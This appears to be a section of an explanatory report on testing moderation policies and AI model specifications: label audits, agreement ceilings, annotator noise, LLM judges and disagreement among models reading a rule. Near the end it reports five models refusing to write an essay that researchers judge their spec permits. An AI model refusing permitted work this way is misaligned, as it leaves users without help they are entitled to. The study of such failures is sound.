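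The audit also changed which system came first. Before it, a rival method that combines the votes of several copies of Llama 3 70B matched 85.7% of the labels, and the best versions of CourtGuard matched 85.5%. After it, the rival matched 89.2% and CourtGuard 90.7%. The procedure was bound to favour CourtGuard, because the auditors looked only at its disagreements with the labels and so left in place any wrong labels it had matched. They also assessed CourtGuard's arguments for its verdicts, which may have influenced them.

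Still, CourtGuard wasn't the only system that agreed with the new labels. The score of Meta's Llama Guard 4, a separately built safety model, rose from 50% to 63% on BeaverTails after only 22 labels changed, so it must already have given the new verdict on nearly all of them. The two systems could share a mistake, but their agreement makes it more likely that the original labels conflicted with ordinary safety policies.

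### What a preference between two answers records

A label that records only which of two answers an annotator preferred doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable. Both might break the rule, or both might be fine and differ in style. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) adds that fixed pairs of answers can't show how often a system would respond in some other way, such as by asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

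A constitution may also fail to determine the choice. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, first ask which answer each principle favours, if any, and then sort the pairs into three kinds:

- Consensus, if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict, if two principles favour different answers. For a user in pain, "Take an aspirin" may do better on being helpful and "See a doctor" on referring people to experts.
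- Indifference, if no principle favours either answer.

They applied this to two public datasets, using 21 principles from an earlier project that gathered principles from members of the public. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were either consensus or indifference. The researchers then measured how often annotators chose against a consensus:

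arbitrariness = consensus pairs on which the annotator chose the opposed answer / consensus pairs on which the annotator made a choice

| Dataset | What the label records | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | General preference | 28.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | General preference | 14.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More helpful answer | 20.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safer answer | 14.0% |

Tossing a coin would score 50%, so 28.9% is high. But "arbitrariness" is a harsh word for it, because Buyl and colleagues borrowed the principles, and neither dataset came with a complete list of its own. Anthropic, which made HH-RLHF, has written that it largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. These annotators had no such principles to misread or ignore, which is what Razeghi suggests people are doing when they choose against a consensus.

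The rate also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because the consensus was its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it on 9.3% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 6.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an answer fits a principle such as "reject cruelty" takes judgment. Some of the human "arbitrariness" must therefore be disagreement with one model's interpretation.

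How well labels match a set of principles depends on which question the annotators answered. PKU-SafeRLHF records separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer, and people went against the same principles six percentage points more often when choosing the more helpful one. A constitution concerned mostly with safety would match the safety labels better than the helpfulness labels, but that difference would not be evidence of its quality.

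Each kind of pair supports a different conclusion about a specification. A mismatch in a consensus pair is worth investigating, because the label may be wrong, the reader may have misapplied a principle, or the list may lack a principle the annotator cared about. In a conflict pair, the label shows how the annotator weighed the principles. The HH-RLHF annotators tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ahead of being helpful or protecting free speech, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm. If a company deliberately ranks helpfulness higher, it will see mismatches in these pairs. In an indifferent pair, the verdict comes from the reader's own habits, so neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence about the specification. Razeghi similarly argues that when principles don't determine a label, the deciding judgment must come from somewhere else, perhaps the annotators'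 instructions or a tie-breaking rule, and can't be identified from the label alone.

### Sorting the mismatches

A list of mismatches therefore mixes several things. The fentanyl answer marked as safe is a fault in the label, at least for anyone who wants to know whether the answer was dangerous. If a policy prohibits telling someone to ask the police about chop shops, the fault is probably in the policy. A toxic request with an empty answer is a change of subject and counts against neither. A platform can separate these without relabelling everything:

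1. Find out exactly what the annotators did. The wording of the question matters, and so do the definition they had, the part of the conversation they saw, and the labels they could choose from. If nobody kept the instructions, have a few people answer the likely candidates on a sample of cases and see which question best reproduces the labels.
2. Write down the new rule's question in the same terms. If the rule concerns answers and the labels concern users' messages, look for a label in the dataset that does fit. WildGuard, for example, stores a separate one for the answer. If there is none, leave those cases out of the score, including the ones that happen to match.
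3. Give the remaining mismatches to reviewers without telling them which verdict came from the old label and which from the new rule, and without showing them a model's argument for either. Ask first what the text of the new rule requires, and then whether that is the right result.
4. If the rule's text requires the old verdict, the reader made a mistake. If it requires the new verdict and the reviewers endorse the result, correct the label. If it requires the new verdict and they reject the result, change the rule. If the text doesn't settle the case, the rule has a gap, and someone with authority over the policy has to fill it.
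5. Put a random sample of the matches through the same review, mixed in with the mismatches so that reviewers can't tell them apart. This can catch shared errors, as well as cases that match only because two different questions happened to have the same answer.

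## How high can agreement with the labels go?

When annotators disagree with each other, no rule can match all their labels, even if they answered the same question the new rule is meant to answer. If three of five people call "Go home, you clown" toxic, a yes-or-no verdict will disagree with at least two of them. The label ceiling is the highest expected agreement score any predictor could achieve on a given set of labels. A score of 82% is excellent if the ceiling is 84% and mediocre if it is 99%, so a platform needs at least a rough idea of the ceiling before it judges a draft by its score.

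### Deriving the ceiling

Take a comment that a share p of the annotator population would call toxic. The platform draws one annotator at random and compares that person's label with a verdict fixed in advance. The verdict "toxic" matches with probability p, and "not toxic" matches with probability 1 − p. The best any predictor can do is give the more popular answer, so the ceiling for that comment is

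max(p, 1 − p)

and the ceiling for a dataset is the average over its comments. Knowing p exactly wouldn't help any further, because chance decides which annotator the platform draws.

Most gold labels are majority votes, and a vote is more predictable than one person. Let q be the larger of p and 1 − p, and let k be an odd number of annotators who label independently. The number of them who give the more popular answer follows a binomial distribution, so the best guess matches the majority with probability

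Σ C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of k.

Suppose 80% of the comments in a dataset are fairly clear, with p = 0.9, and the other 20% are divided, with p = 0.6.

| Compared with | Ceiling, clear comments | Ceiling, divided comments | Ceiling, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 60% | 84% |
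| Majority of three | 97.2% | 64.8% | 90.7% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| Majority of eleven | over 99.9% | 75.3% | 95.0% |

As the panel grows, the ceiling for agreement with its majority vote approaches 100%, even though people disagree as much as before. The ceiling therefore measures how repeatable the vote is, and it can be high even when a large minority objects to the result.

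The ceiling also depends on the measure. Suppose only 1% of annotators would see harassment in each of 950 comments, and 60% would see it in each of another 50. If one annotator labels each comment, the best possible accuracy is about 97%, but the best possible F1 is about 0.67. A rule reaches that F1 by flagging exactly those 50 comments. On average, 30 of the flags would match, out of about 39.5 comments labelled as harassment, which gives an F1 of roughly 2 × 30 / (50 + 39.5). Berlin and Swanda's amended harassment rule reached an F1 of 0.65, which could be close to the limit or far below it, depending on how much the annotators varied.

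### Why agreement between annotators is not the limit

A model can agree with the labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, although people often quote the agreement between annotators as "human performance" and assume that no model can properly exceed it. Two annotators drawn at random give the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the example, that is 82% on the clear comments, 52% on the divided ones, and 76% overall. The ceiling for a model is 84% against one annotator and 93% against a majority of five.

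The gap arises because either of two annotators may hold the minority view of a comment, whereas the ideal predictor always predicts the majority view. Using a majority vote as the label removes most of the minority views from the labels too. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, credits Richie and colleagues with showing this in simulations in 2022.

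A single annotator from outside the panel would match the majority of five on 82% of the comments. A model could score 90%, eight points higher, just by predicting which answer is more popular. Such a model would be superhuman only in the sense that it predicts votes better than most annotators do.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses agreement between annotators for a different purpose, to limit how accurate the annotators themselves can be. Suppose that each comment has a correct verdict that nobody can observe, and that the average annotator gives it with probability a. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, two annotators are both right with probability at least a². Whenever both are right they also agree, so a² can't exceed the average agreement between annotators, and

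a ≤ √(average agreement).

If annotators agree 76% of the time, the average annotator is right at most 87% of the time. This argument can prove that a model beats the average annotator only if the model is right more than 87% of the time, and the platform can't observe the model's accuracy either. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on accuracy. If all the annotators share the same prejudice, they agree 100% of the time, and their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100% without violating the bound.

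### Removing annotators' inconsistency

The 84% ceiling is calculated as if every minority label were a real difference of opinion, but some are slips. An annotator who labels the same comment twice will sometimes give two different answers. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this noise and keep the disagreement between people. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the comment many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers.

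Let f be the probability that a recorded label differs from the annotator's primary label. When someone labels a comment twice, the answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If annotators contradict themselves on 18% of repeated comments, f is 10%. For yes-or-no labels, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is then

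p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

where p is the share of recorded labels that are "toxic". If p is 0.82, p* is 0.9, and if p is 0.58, p* is 0.6. So the example dataset, recorded by annotators who slip 10% of the time, would appear to have a ceiling of 77% against one annotator. Removing the slips restores it to 84%.

Few datasets contain enough repeated questions to measure f for each person and comment. Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar levels of disagreement, assuming that people change their answers more often on borderline ones. Where a dataset has no repeats, they predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as slips. On a large public set of toxicity labels from Jigsaw, a Google unit, they estimated the average f at 12% with the first method and 16% with the second.

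They then drew new test labels from the corrected shares, so that one comment could count as toxic for some people and not for others. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. Published toxicity classifiers had reached 0.95 against the usual aggregated labels. An imaginary classifier that always gave the majority's answer reached only 0.73 against individual people's primary labels. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) gives corresponding figures of 62% accuracy for misinformation and 0.79 for pornography. The correction changed little for object recognition, where people rarely disagree.

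Real models scored 0.95, while 0.73 is the score for a perfect imitation of the majority, so the drop is not a fall in one classifier's score. The same imitation would have scored 1.0 against the aggregated labels. The 0.73 is a limit only for a classifier that must answer yes or no by following the majority. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would get a higher ROC AUC. But a platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, so the lower figure is a fair indication of how many people will object even when the platform's rule always follows the majority.

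The correction can erase the labels of a small minority. If 8% of annotators call a comment toxic and f is 10%, the formula gives a negative share, which the method sets to zero. That is right if the 8% pressed the wrong key, but if they were the only ones to recognise a coded insult, the method discards the best-informed labels and raises the apparent ceiling.

A platform can estimate the ceiling early because the estimate needs far less data than training a classifier does. Gordon and colleagues suggest collecting a small pilot set, scoring the imaginary majority classifier on it, and redesigning the task if the score is poor. They say 1,000 examples are enough for a reliable estimate.

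### Keeping the ceiling and the test apart

A pilot needs several labels per comment, because nobody can observe p directly. Using the vote shares as estimates of p, so that a three-to-two vote means p = 0.6 and a unanimous vote means p = 1, overestimates the ceiling on average. For example, three annotators will agree unanimously on 28% of the comments that split the population 60 to 40, which makes those comments look perfectly predictable. In the example dataset, the true ceiling on agreement with one annotator is 84%, but this method would give 88% with three votes per comment and 86% with five.

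Scoring the platform's policy on the same votes used to set the ceiling creates another problem, because chance variation in those votes affects both numbers. The predictor from the earlier example, which repeats the majority of the first three votes, would match 88% of those votes but only 81% of new annotators' votes, because it has copied some of the chance variation in the first three.

Inoshita splits the annotators of each item into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the classifier. If the number of annotators is odd, the extra one goes to the first group, because estimating the ceiling is harder. As a check, Inoshita also scores a predictor built from the first group's labels against the second group's labels. The result should agree with the calculated ceiling.

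The method also fixes in advance which ceiling applies. A classifier scored against one random annotator needs a ceiling for one random annotator, one scored against majority votes needs the binomial kind, and one that predicts the whole distribution of votes needs a third kind. If a classifier still beats its ceiling by more than the margin of error, Inoshita's rule is to treat the result as a sign of a possible error, never as superhuman performance. The estimated ceiling may be too low, the classifier may have had access to the test labels, or someone may have compared the score with the wrong kind of ceiling.

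The main test used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions by about 3.4 people each. With the labels grouped into seven categories, a widely used classifier was wrong 39% of the time against a random annotator. Inoshita then estimated how much of that error no classifier could avoid, using several statistical methods:

- Taking the votes at face value, after removing suspected slips, put the unavoidable part at 38% of the classifier's errors.
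- Taking them at face value without that correction put it at about 52%.
- Methods that correct for the small number of votes put it between 90% and 103%.

The same classifier can therefore be far below the ceiling, at it, or slightly above it, depending on a choice that most benchmark reports never mention. Inoshita considers only one claim safe, that at least 33% of the errors were unavoidable. This is the lowest figure across all the variations, rounded down. The result also varied by classifier, with five classifiers ranging from 73% to 101% under one of the correcting methods.

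Results for offensive language were similar. On the tweets that Lu and colleagues also used, which have five annotators each, an off-the-shelf classifier was wrong 33% of the time, and 41% to 64% of those errors were unavoidable. These figures imply a ceiling of roughly 79% to 86% agreement with a single annotator. The classifier had not been trained on that dataset, so its distance from the ceiling doesn't show how close a better classifier could get.

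Splitting the annotators removes the shared noise but leaves even fewer votes for estimating the ceiling. With three annotators, two are used to estimate the ceiling and one to score the classifier. No statistical correction can recover much about a population from two people, and Inoshita accepts that slips and real disagreement can't be fully separated with so few annotators. A platform with money for 3,000 more labels would probably learn more about its ceiling from 20 labels on each of 150 randomly chosen comments than from three labels on each of 1,000.

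### When annotators find both answers reasonable

All of these methods assume that each annotator has one answer to give. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They study how to choose a judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' output in place of people. The usual method is to pick the model that agrees most with human labels. Those labels nearly always come from forced choice, in which a rater must select one option. Raters could instead mark every option they consider reasonable, and the researchers call the marked options a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and both.

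When raters must choose a single label, information is lost that adding more raters can't recover. Suppose that 40% of raters select "toxic" for a comment. Two different populations could produce this result. In the first, 40% think only "toxic" is reasonable and 60% think only "not toxic" is. In the second, 10% think only "toxic" is reasonable, 90% accept both answers, and a third of that 90% happen to select "toxic". The labels are identical, but 40% of the first population consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, compared with everyone in the second.

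Guerdan and colleagues describe the relation with matrices. If θ is the distribution of response sets for an item, E the table of probabilities that a rater marks the wrong set by mistake, and F the table of probabilities that a rater with a given set selects each single option, then the distribution of forced choices is

O = F(Eθ).

When raters can accept both answers, infinitely many distributions θ produce the same O. For two options, the missing information comes down to one number, β, the probability that a rater who selected "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Leaving mistakes aside, if a share o selected "toxic", the share who consider it reasonable is

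o + β(1 − o).

If o is 40% and β is 0.3, 58% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" reasonable would remove this one, although most raters selected "not toxic".

This can lead a platform to choose the wrong judge. Suppose human raters accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" as answers for some borderline comments, but select "not toxic" when they must choose one, to give the writer the benefit of the doubt. Model A also accepts both answers but selects "toxic", to be cautious. Model B accepts only "not toxic". Model B matches every forced-choice label, and model A matches none. But if the platform removes any comment that raters could reasonably call toxic, model A makes the same decisions as the raters would, and model B makes the opposite ones.

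*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an early version of the work, reports an experiment in which five commercial models rated comments from the Civil Comments dataset for toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets. The researchers later extended the experiment to 11 rating tasks, including the factual consistency and fluency of summaries. In a version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by the usual measure, but its decisions to allow or suppress a comment were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. The published version covers nine models and reports a largest loss of 31% on any task.

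Models differed widely in how they broke ties. On the fluency of summaries, the estimated β ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that task under the usual validation, and choosing it increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. On one set of logical inference questions, however, the same judge was best by both measures.

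The evidence about human raters is weaker than these figures suggest. The datasets contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume values of β for the raters and calculate the response sets from them. They tried the range of values they had estimated for the models, but people may fall outside it. They also kept β fixed within each task, though it may vary from comment to comment. In addition, they defined good decisions in terms of response sets, which favors a method that selects judges by response sets. If a platform wants to know which single answer most people would give, forced choice is the right format.

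The proposed remedies take less work than relabelling everything. The best is to define a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, raters can mark every reasonable answer, and the platform can compare the share who accept each one with the model's corresponding share. If forced-choice labels already exist, the platform can estimate β from items that have both kinds of answer. About 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit in the experiments, though these paired answers were also simulated.

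The same distortion can affect a comparison between two drafts of a policy. Suppose one draft adds the sentence "When in doubt, leave the comment up", which happens to match the old moderators' habit. Its score may rise sharply, although both drafts prohibit the same things in every clear case. The sentence may well belong in the policy, but the gain comes from matching how the moderators decided unclear cases and isn't evidence that the draft describes harassment better.

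### Comparing a score with the ceiling

If the platform's labels are majority votes of five, and its 1,000 comments are split as in the table, 800 clear and 200 divided, even the ideal predictor would mismatch about 70 labels on average, about 63 on divided comments and seven on clear ones. A draft with 150 mismatches scores 85%, eight points below the ceiling. Random variation in the votes can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but a misreading by the model that applied the policy could, and so could a deliberate change in the policy. Reviewers would do best to start with the clear comments, where mismatches are rarely due to who happened to be on the panel.

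Once a draft scores near the ceiling, this test can detect little further improvement. The difference between drafts that score 92% and 93% could easily be noise, and a drafter who keeps revising for a higher score will mostly be fitting the text to accidents in the labels.

A score near the ceiling is weakest as evidence about the divided comments. On these, the majority answer matches a single annotator 60% of the time and the minority answer 40%, so choosing the minority answer loses only a fifth of a match on average. A draft could give the minority answer on 50 of the 200 divided comments, and its expected score would still be within one point of the ceiling. On clear comments, just 12 or 13 minority answers would lower the score as much. Policy changes are usually about divided comments, so the score is least sensitive where drafters most need it to be.

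A score slightly above the ceiling may be luck, because the ceiling is an average and the score on any particular set of votes can be higher. For 1,000 comments with one label each, a difference of two points in either direction is not unusual. A larger excess points to a mistake in the test. If the dataset is public, the model that applied the policy may have been trained on it, including the labels. A program may have fitted the rules to the same votes used to score them. Or the platform may have measured agreement with majority votes but used the ceiling for one annotator. In the example, an ordinary score of 90% would then appear to exceed the ceiling by six points.

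A score at the ceiling isn't evidence that the rule is right, because a predictor reaches the ceiling by giving the annotators' most popular answer to every comment, and that answer may differ from the intended verdict. Suppose the 200 divided comments use an insult that only members of the targeted group reliably recognise. Those members make up most of the 40% who object, and after hearing from them, the people responsible for the policy decide that they are right. The correct rule would then match an expected 86% of the majority labels, compared with 93% for a rule that follows the majority. If the moderators all made the same mistake on some comments, as with the messages to the teenager, the ceiling on those comments is 100%, and the correct rule can't reach it.

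More detailed instructions can raise the highest possible agreement with the labels without making the labels better. Detailed guidelines like those Röttger and colleagues tested make annotators agree more often, so their labels become easier to predict. A guideline to ignore insults against one religion would have the same effect if the annotators followed it.

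## Is agreement among a rule's readers a better test?

Because old labels can mislead in many ways, a platform might test its harassment policy without them. It could give the policy to several readers, have each apply it independently to the same comments, and look at where their verdicts differ. If one reader removes "Go home, you clown" and another leaves it up, the policy probably doesn't settle the case. This test doesn't require knowing the right verdict, and it is inexpensive when the readers are language models.

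Berlin and Swanda argue for judging content moderation definitions by whether their readers agree. They treat a short definition as incomplete when models from different companies read it and disagree, and they assume that each model filled the gap from its training. A majority vote among the models would leave the gap in place, so they propose rewriting the definition until the models agree.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, state the same idea formally. Let P(y) be the share of reasonable interpreters who reach verdict y when they apply the rules C to a scenario s. Their disagreement is the entropy

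D_C(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.72 when one reader in five dissents and 0.97 when five readers split three to two. The best rules are then

C* = argmin over C of [ max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ]

or, in words, the rules with the least disagreement in their worst scenario, after adding a penalty Ω for faults such as excessive length. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers had five models apply 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

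### Three hundred lines instead of a paragraph

Berlin and Swanda tested how much a longer text helps. They call their policies constitutions, but each covers only one category. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. It lets a reader flag a conversation only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. It lists what does and doesn't count as each of these, and includes worked examples and rulings on past edge cases. They compared it with a one-paragraph definition.

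Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, once under the paragraph and once under the constitution. Berlin and Swanda included extra suspected violations and weighted the results to reflect how rare violations are in practice. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, each model disagreed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent, first under the paragraph and then under the constitution.

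| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Disagreement fell in every comparison. The headline 57-fold reduction comes from GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. Across all 30 comparisons, including those about the content of the conversation, the median reduction was a little over fivefold.

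Part of the drop may come from readers flagging fewer comments. Under the harassment constitution, readers flag a comment only when all three elements are unambiguously present, and they exclude fiction without a real target and abuse aimed at the chatbot. Two readers who each flag 50 of 1,000 comments at random will disagree on about 95 of them. If each flags only one at random, they will disagree on about two, though they are no better at agreeing on which comments break the rule. One of Berlin and Swanda's samples contained only 16 harassment cases under the constitution. The models had far fewer disputes, but kappa would better measure how well they agreed about violations.

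They also compared models with people on 392 conversations from HarmBench, the benchmark whose categories have no written definitions. Three annotators and three models read the same constitutions. For non-violent crime, the annotators did not all agree on the user's intent in 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. The gap was smaller for hate speech (23 against 13.5) and for harassment (43 against 38, a difference of about two of the 392 conversations).

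The large gap for non-violent crime is about 85 conversations, and one ruling may explain much of it. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. They suggest that nobody can keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind while labelling, so people fall back on intuition. That is plausible, but 100 cases would be much stronger evidence for it if they didn't all repeat the same ruling.

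### Does a split point to the text?

Readers can also disagree because one of them misreads the rule. When GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, disagreed with Opus under the constitution, it was stricter in 93% of cases. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. Rewriting the policy to fix such disagreements would be a mistake.

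Disagreement is more informative when the readers are stronger. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes, so the maximum is 0.5. Disagreement averaged about 0.08 on texts where the three people agreed and about 0.24 where they didn't. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed more with the people. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

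Even capable readers with a long text disagree on some cases. The three strongest models in Berlin and Swanda's study still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. The researchers checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous, and that each model could cite a different provision of the same constitution. One user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus treated the request as educational, while the other five models treated it as a request for help with cybercrime. The constitution allows a plausible lawful purpose but doesn't specify how suspicious a reader should be.

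### Turning disagreements into rulings

Berlin and Swanda use such disputes to repair the text. When models split on a conversation, an AI agent traces the split to a section of the constitution and drafts a narrow edit, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then relabel the same test set to check that the edit resolved the dispute without creating new ones. One edit to the harassment constitution established that quoting a threat to report it isn't harassing content, and another established that asking a chatbot to polish a threat shows harassing intent. The reviewer turned down suggestions that would have changed the category's scope, and a few that contradicted earlier rulings.

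A series of these edits raised F1 for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65. In the appendix that reports this, Berlin and Swanda don't say outright which labels they scored against. HarmBench's own categories don't fit, because most of the first version's misses concerned defamation, which *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, files under misinformation. But all four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 misses as harassment, so Berlin and Swanda very probably used the annotators' labels. If so, their evidence that the method improved the rule depends on human labels, even though the method was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

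The reported error rates imply that the annotators found about 40 cases of harassment. The first version of the constitution caught 14 of them, and the amended version caught about 21. The annotators also worked from a constitution, and if theirs was newer than the first version, the comparison favoured the amended version.

Berlin and Swanda also read similar mismatches in opposite ways. In the main text, they say the annotators were wrong to flag political criticism of public figures. In the appendix, they count the requests to defame politicians as cases the rule missed. These positions are compatible, since falsely accusing a minister of a crime is different from criticising the minister. But someone had to make that distinction, because the models' disagreement could only show that it was missing.

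He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured how much the human decision adds. Their codebook, a set of written labelling rules, sorts what tutors say to students into 30 categories. Six models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers tried several ways of revising it based on the models' disagreements. They scored each version by how well the six models' combined labels matched two education experts' labels on other remarks.

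| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model from the disputes alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revision, with experts editing 12 of the categories | 53.7% |
| Revised by a model from experts' answers to questions about the disputes (best variant) | 60.5% |
| Revised by a model from experts' labels and reasons on 120 disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% |

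The disputes showed where the codebook was unclear, but the model couldn't infer which side of a boundary the experts wanted. Having the experts edit its proposals barely helped, which may also be a problem for Berlin and Swanda's loop, where a person mostly reviews drafted edits. The experts did better when they judged the disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers and explained their reasons. They labelled those remarks after their own six months of work, so the comparison with their revision is not entirely fair. The study also covers only one project and again measures success by agreement with human labels.

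### When all five models fail their own spec

Researchers can also use disagreement to examine a specification after a company has trained models on it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew pairs of values and, for each pair, had a model write a request that forces a choice between the two, along with two versions that each push towards one side. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

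The method produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers took the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement.

They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec and voted on each answer. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous, so in some of these failures the judges couldn't tell what the Spec required.

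Zhang and colleagues trace such failures to the Spec because five very different answers cover much of what a model could do. If the Spec allowed any of those approaches, at least one answer should have passed. They argue that in some scenarios no answer can pass. The Spec tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could serve either research or harm, complying breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.

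The failures cluster by scenario. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers passed in 17.9% and all five failed in 5.1%. If the answers had failed independently at the same rate, and all five had still passed in 17.9% of scenarios, all five would have failed in only about 0.2%.

The Spec is only one possible cause of the clustering. The five models come from one company and may share a flaw that training didn't remove. The requests put pressure on the models, which could make their answers more varied and worse even under a perfectly clear rule. OpenAI first released GPT-4o, one of the five models, in 2024, before the April 2025 version of the Spec that the researchers used. A judge that misreads a principle may also wrongly fail all five answers. When the researchers counted an answer as failing if any one judge objected, the 9.7% rose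 to 49.4%, so the result depends heavily on how they combined the judges' verdicts.

The judges' disagreement is more direct evidence about the text, because they were all reading it to answer the same question. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. OpenAI could settle the point by deciding how to treat omissions and adding a sentence about them.

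Models may behave differently even where the specification has no gap. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon from household items, all five models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Spec isn't detailed enough to tell good answers from better ones, though a company may be content to permit both.

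Models can also agree on a response that breaks the rule. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation because, under the Spec, no topic is off limits and models should present views from across the range of opinion. But the Spec also has principles about factual accuracy, which could support the refusal. A search for disagreement would have missed this case, whether the models or the Spec were at fault.

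### A perfectly clear bad rule

Suppose the platform replaced its policy with the rule that every comment with an even number of words is harassment. It would remove "Go home, you clown" (four words) and "Thank you" (two), but keep "I will kill you tomorrow" (five). Any two readers who count correctly would agree on all 1,000 comments. In the formula from He, Nadeem and colleagues, this rule would have no disagreement, and it would also avoid a penalty for length. A penalty for straying far from the original text might rule it out, but would equally count against a good rewrite of a bad policy.

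Nobody would adopt this rule, but smaller versions of the problem are harder to notice. Nakamura and colleagues point out that researchers can make a measurement easy to repeat by counting a keyword, but the count usually no longer measures the concept they cared about. They also warn that putting every unclear text in the "no" category can raise agreement for the wrong reason. A drafter who tries only to reduce disagreement will tend to write rules such as "more than three messages in a day". Readers can apply that rule easily, but it allows someone to send three cruel messages every day.

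The forty mildly unkind messages to one teenager show why the repair loop can't choose between rulings. Suppose readers of the draft policy disagree about whether to remove them. Adding "Judge each message by itself" would end the dispute and leave all forty messages up. Adding "Consider messages to the same person together, even if they come from different senders" would also end it, but could allow all forty to be taken down. Both edits would get the same score for consistency. Berlin and Swanda leave this choice to a person and describe it as a decision about what the category should mean.

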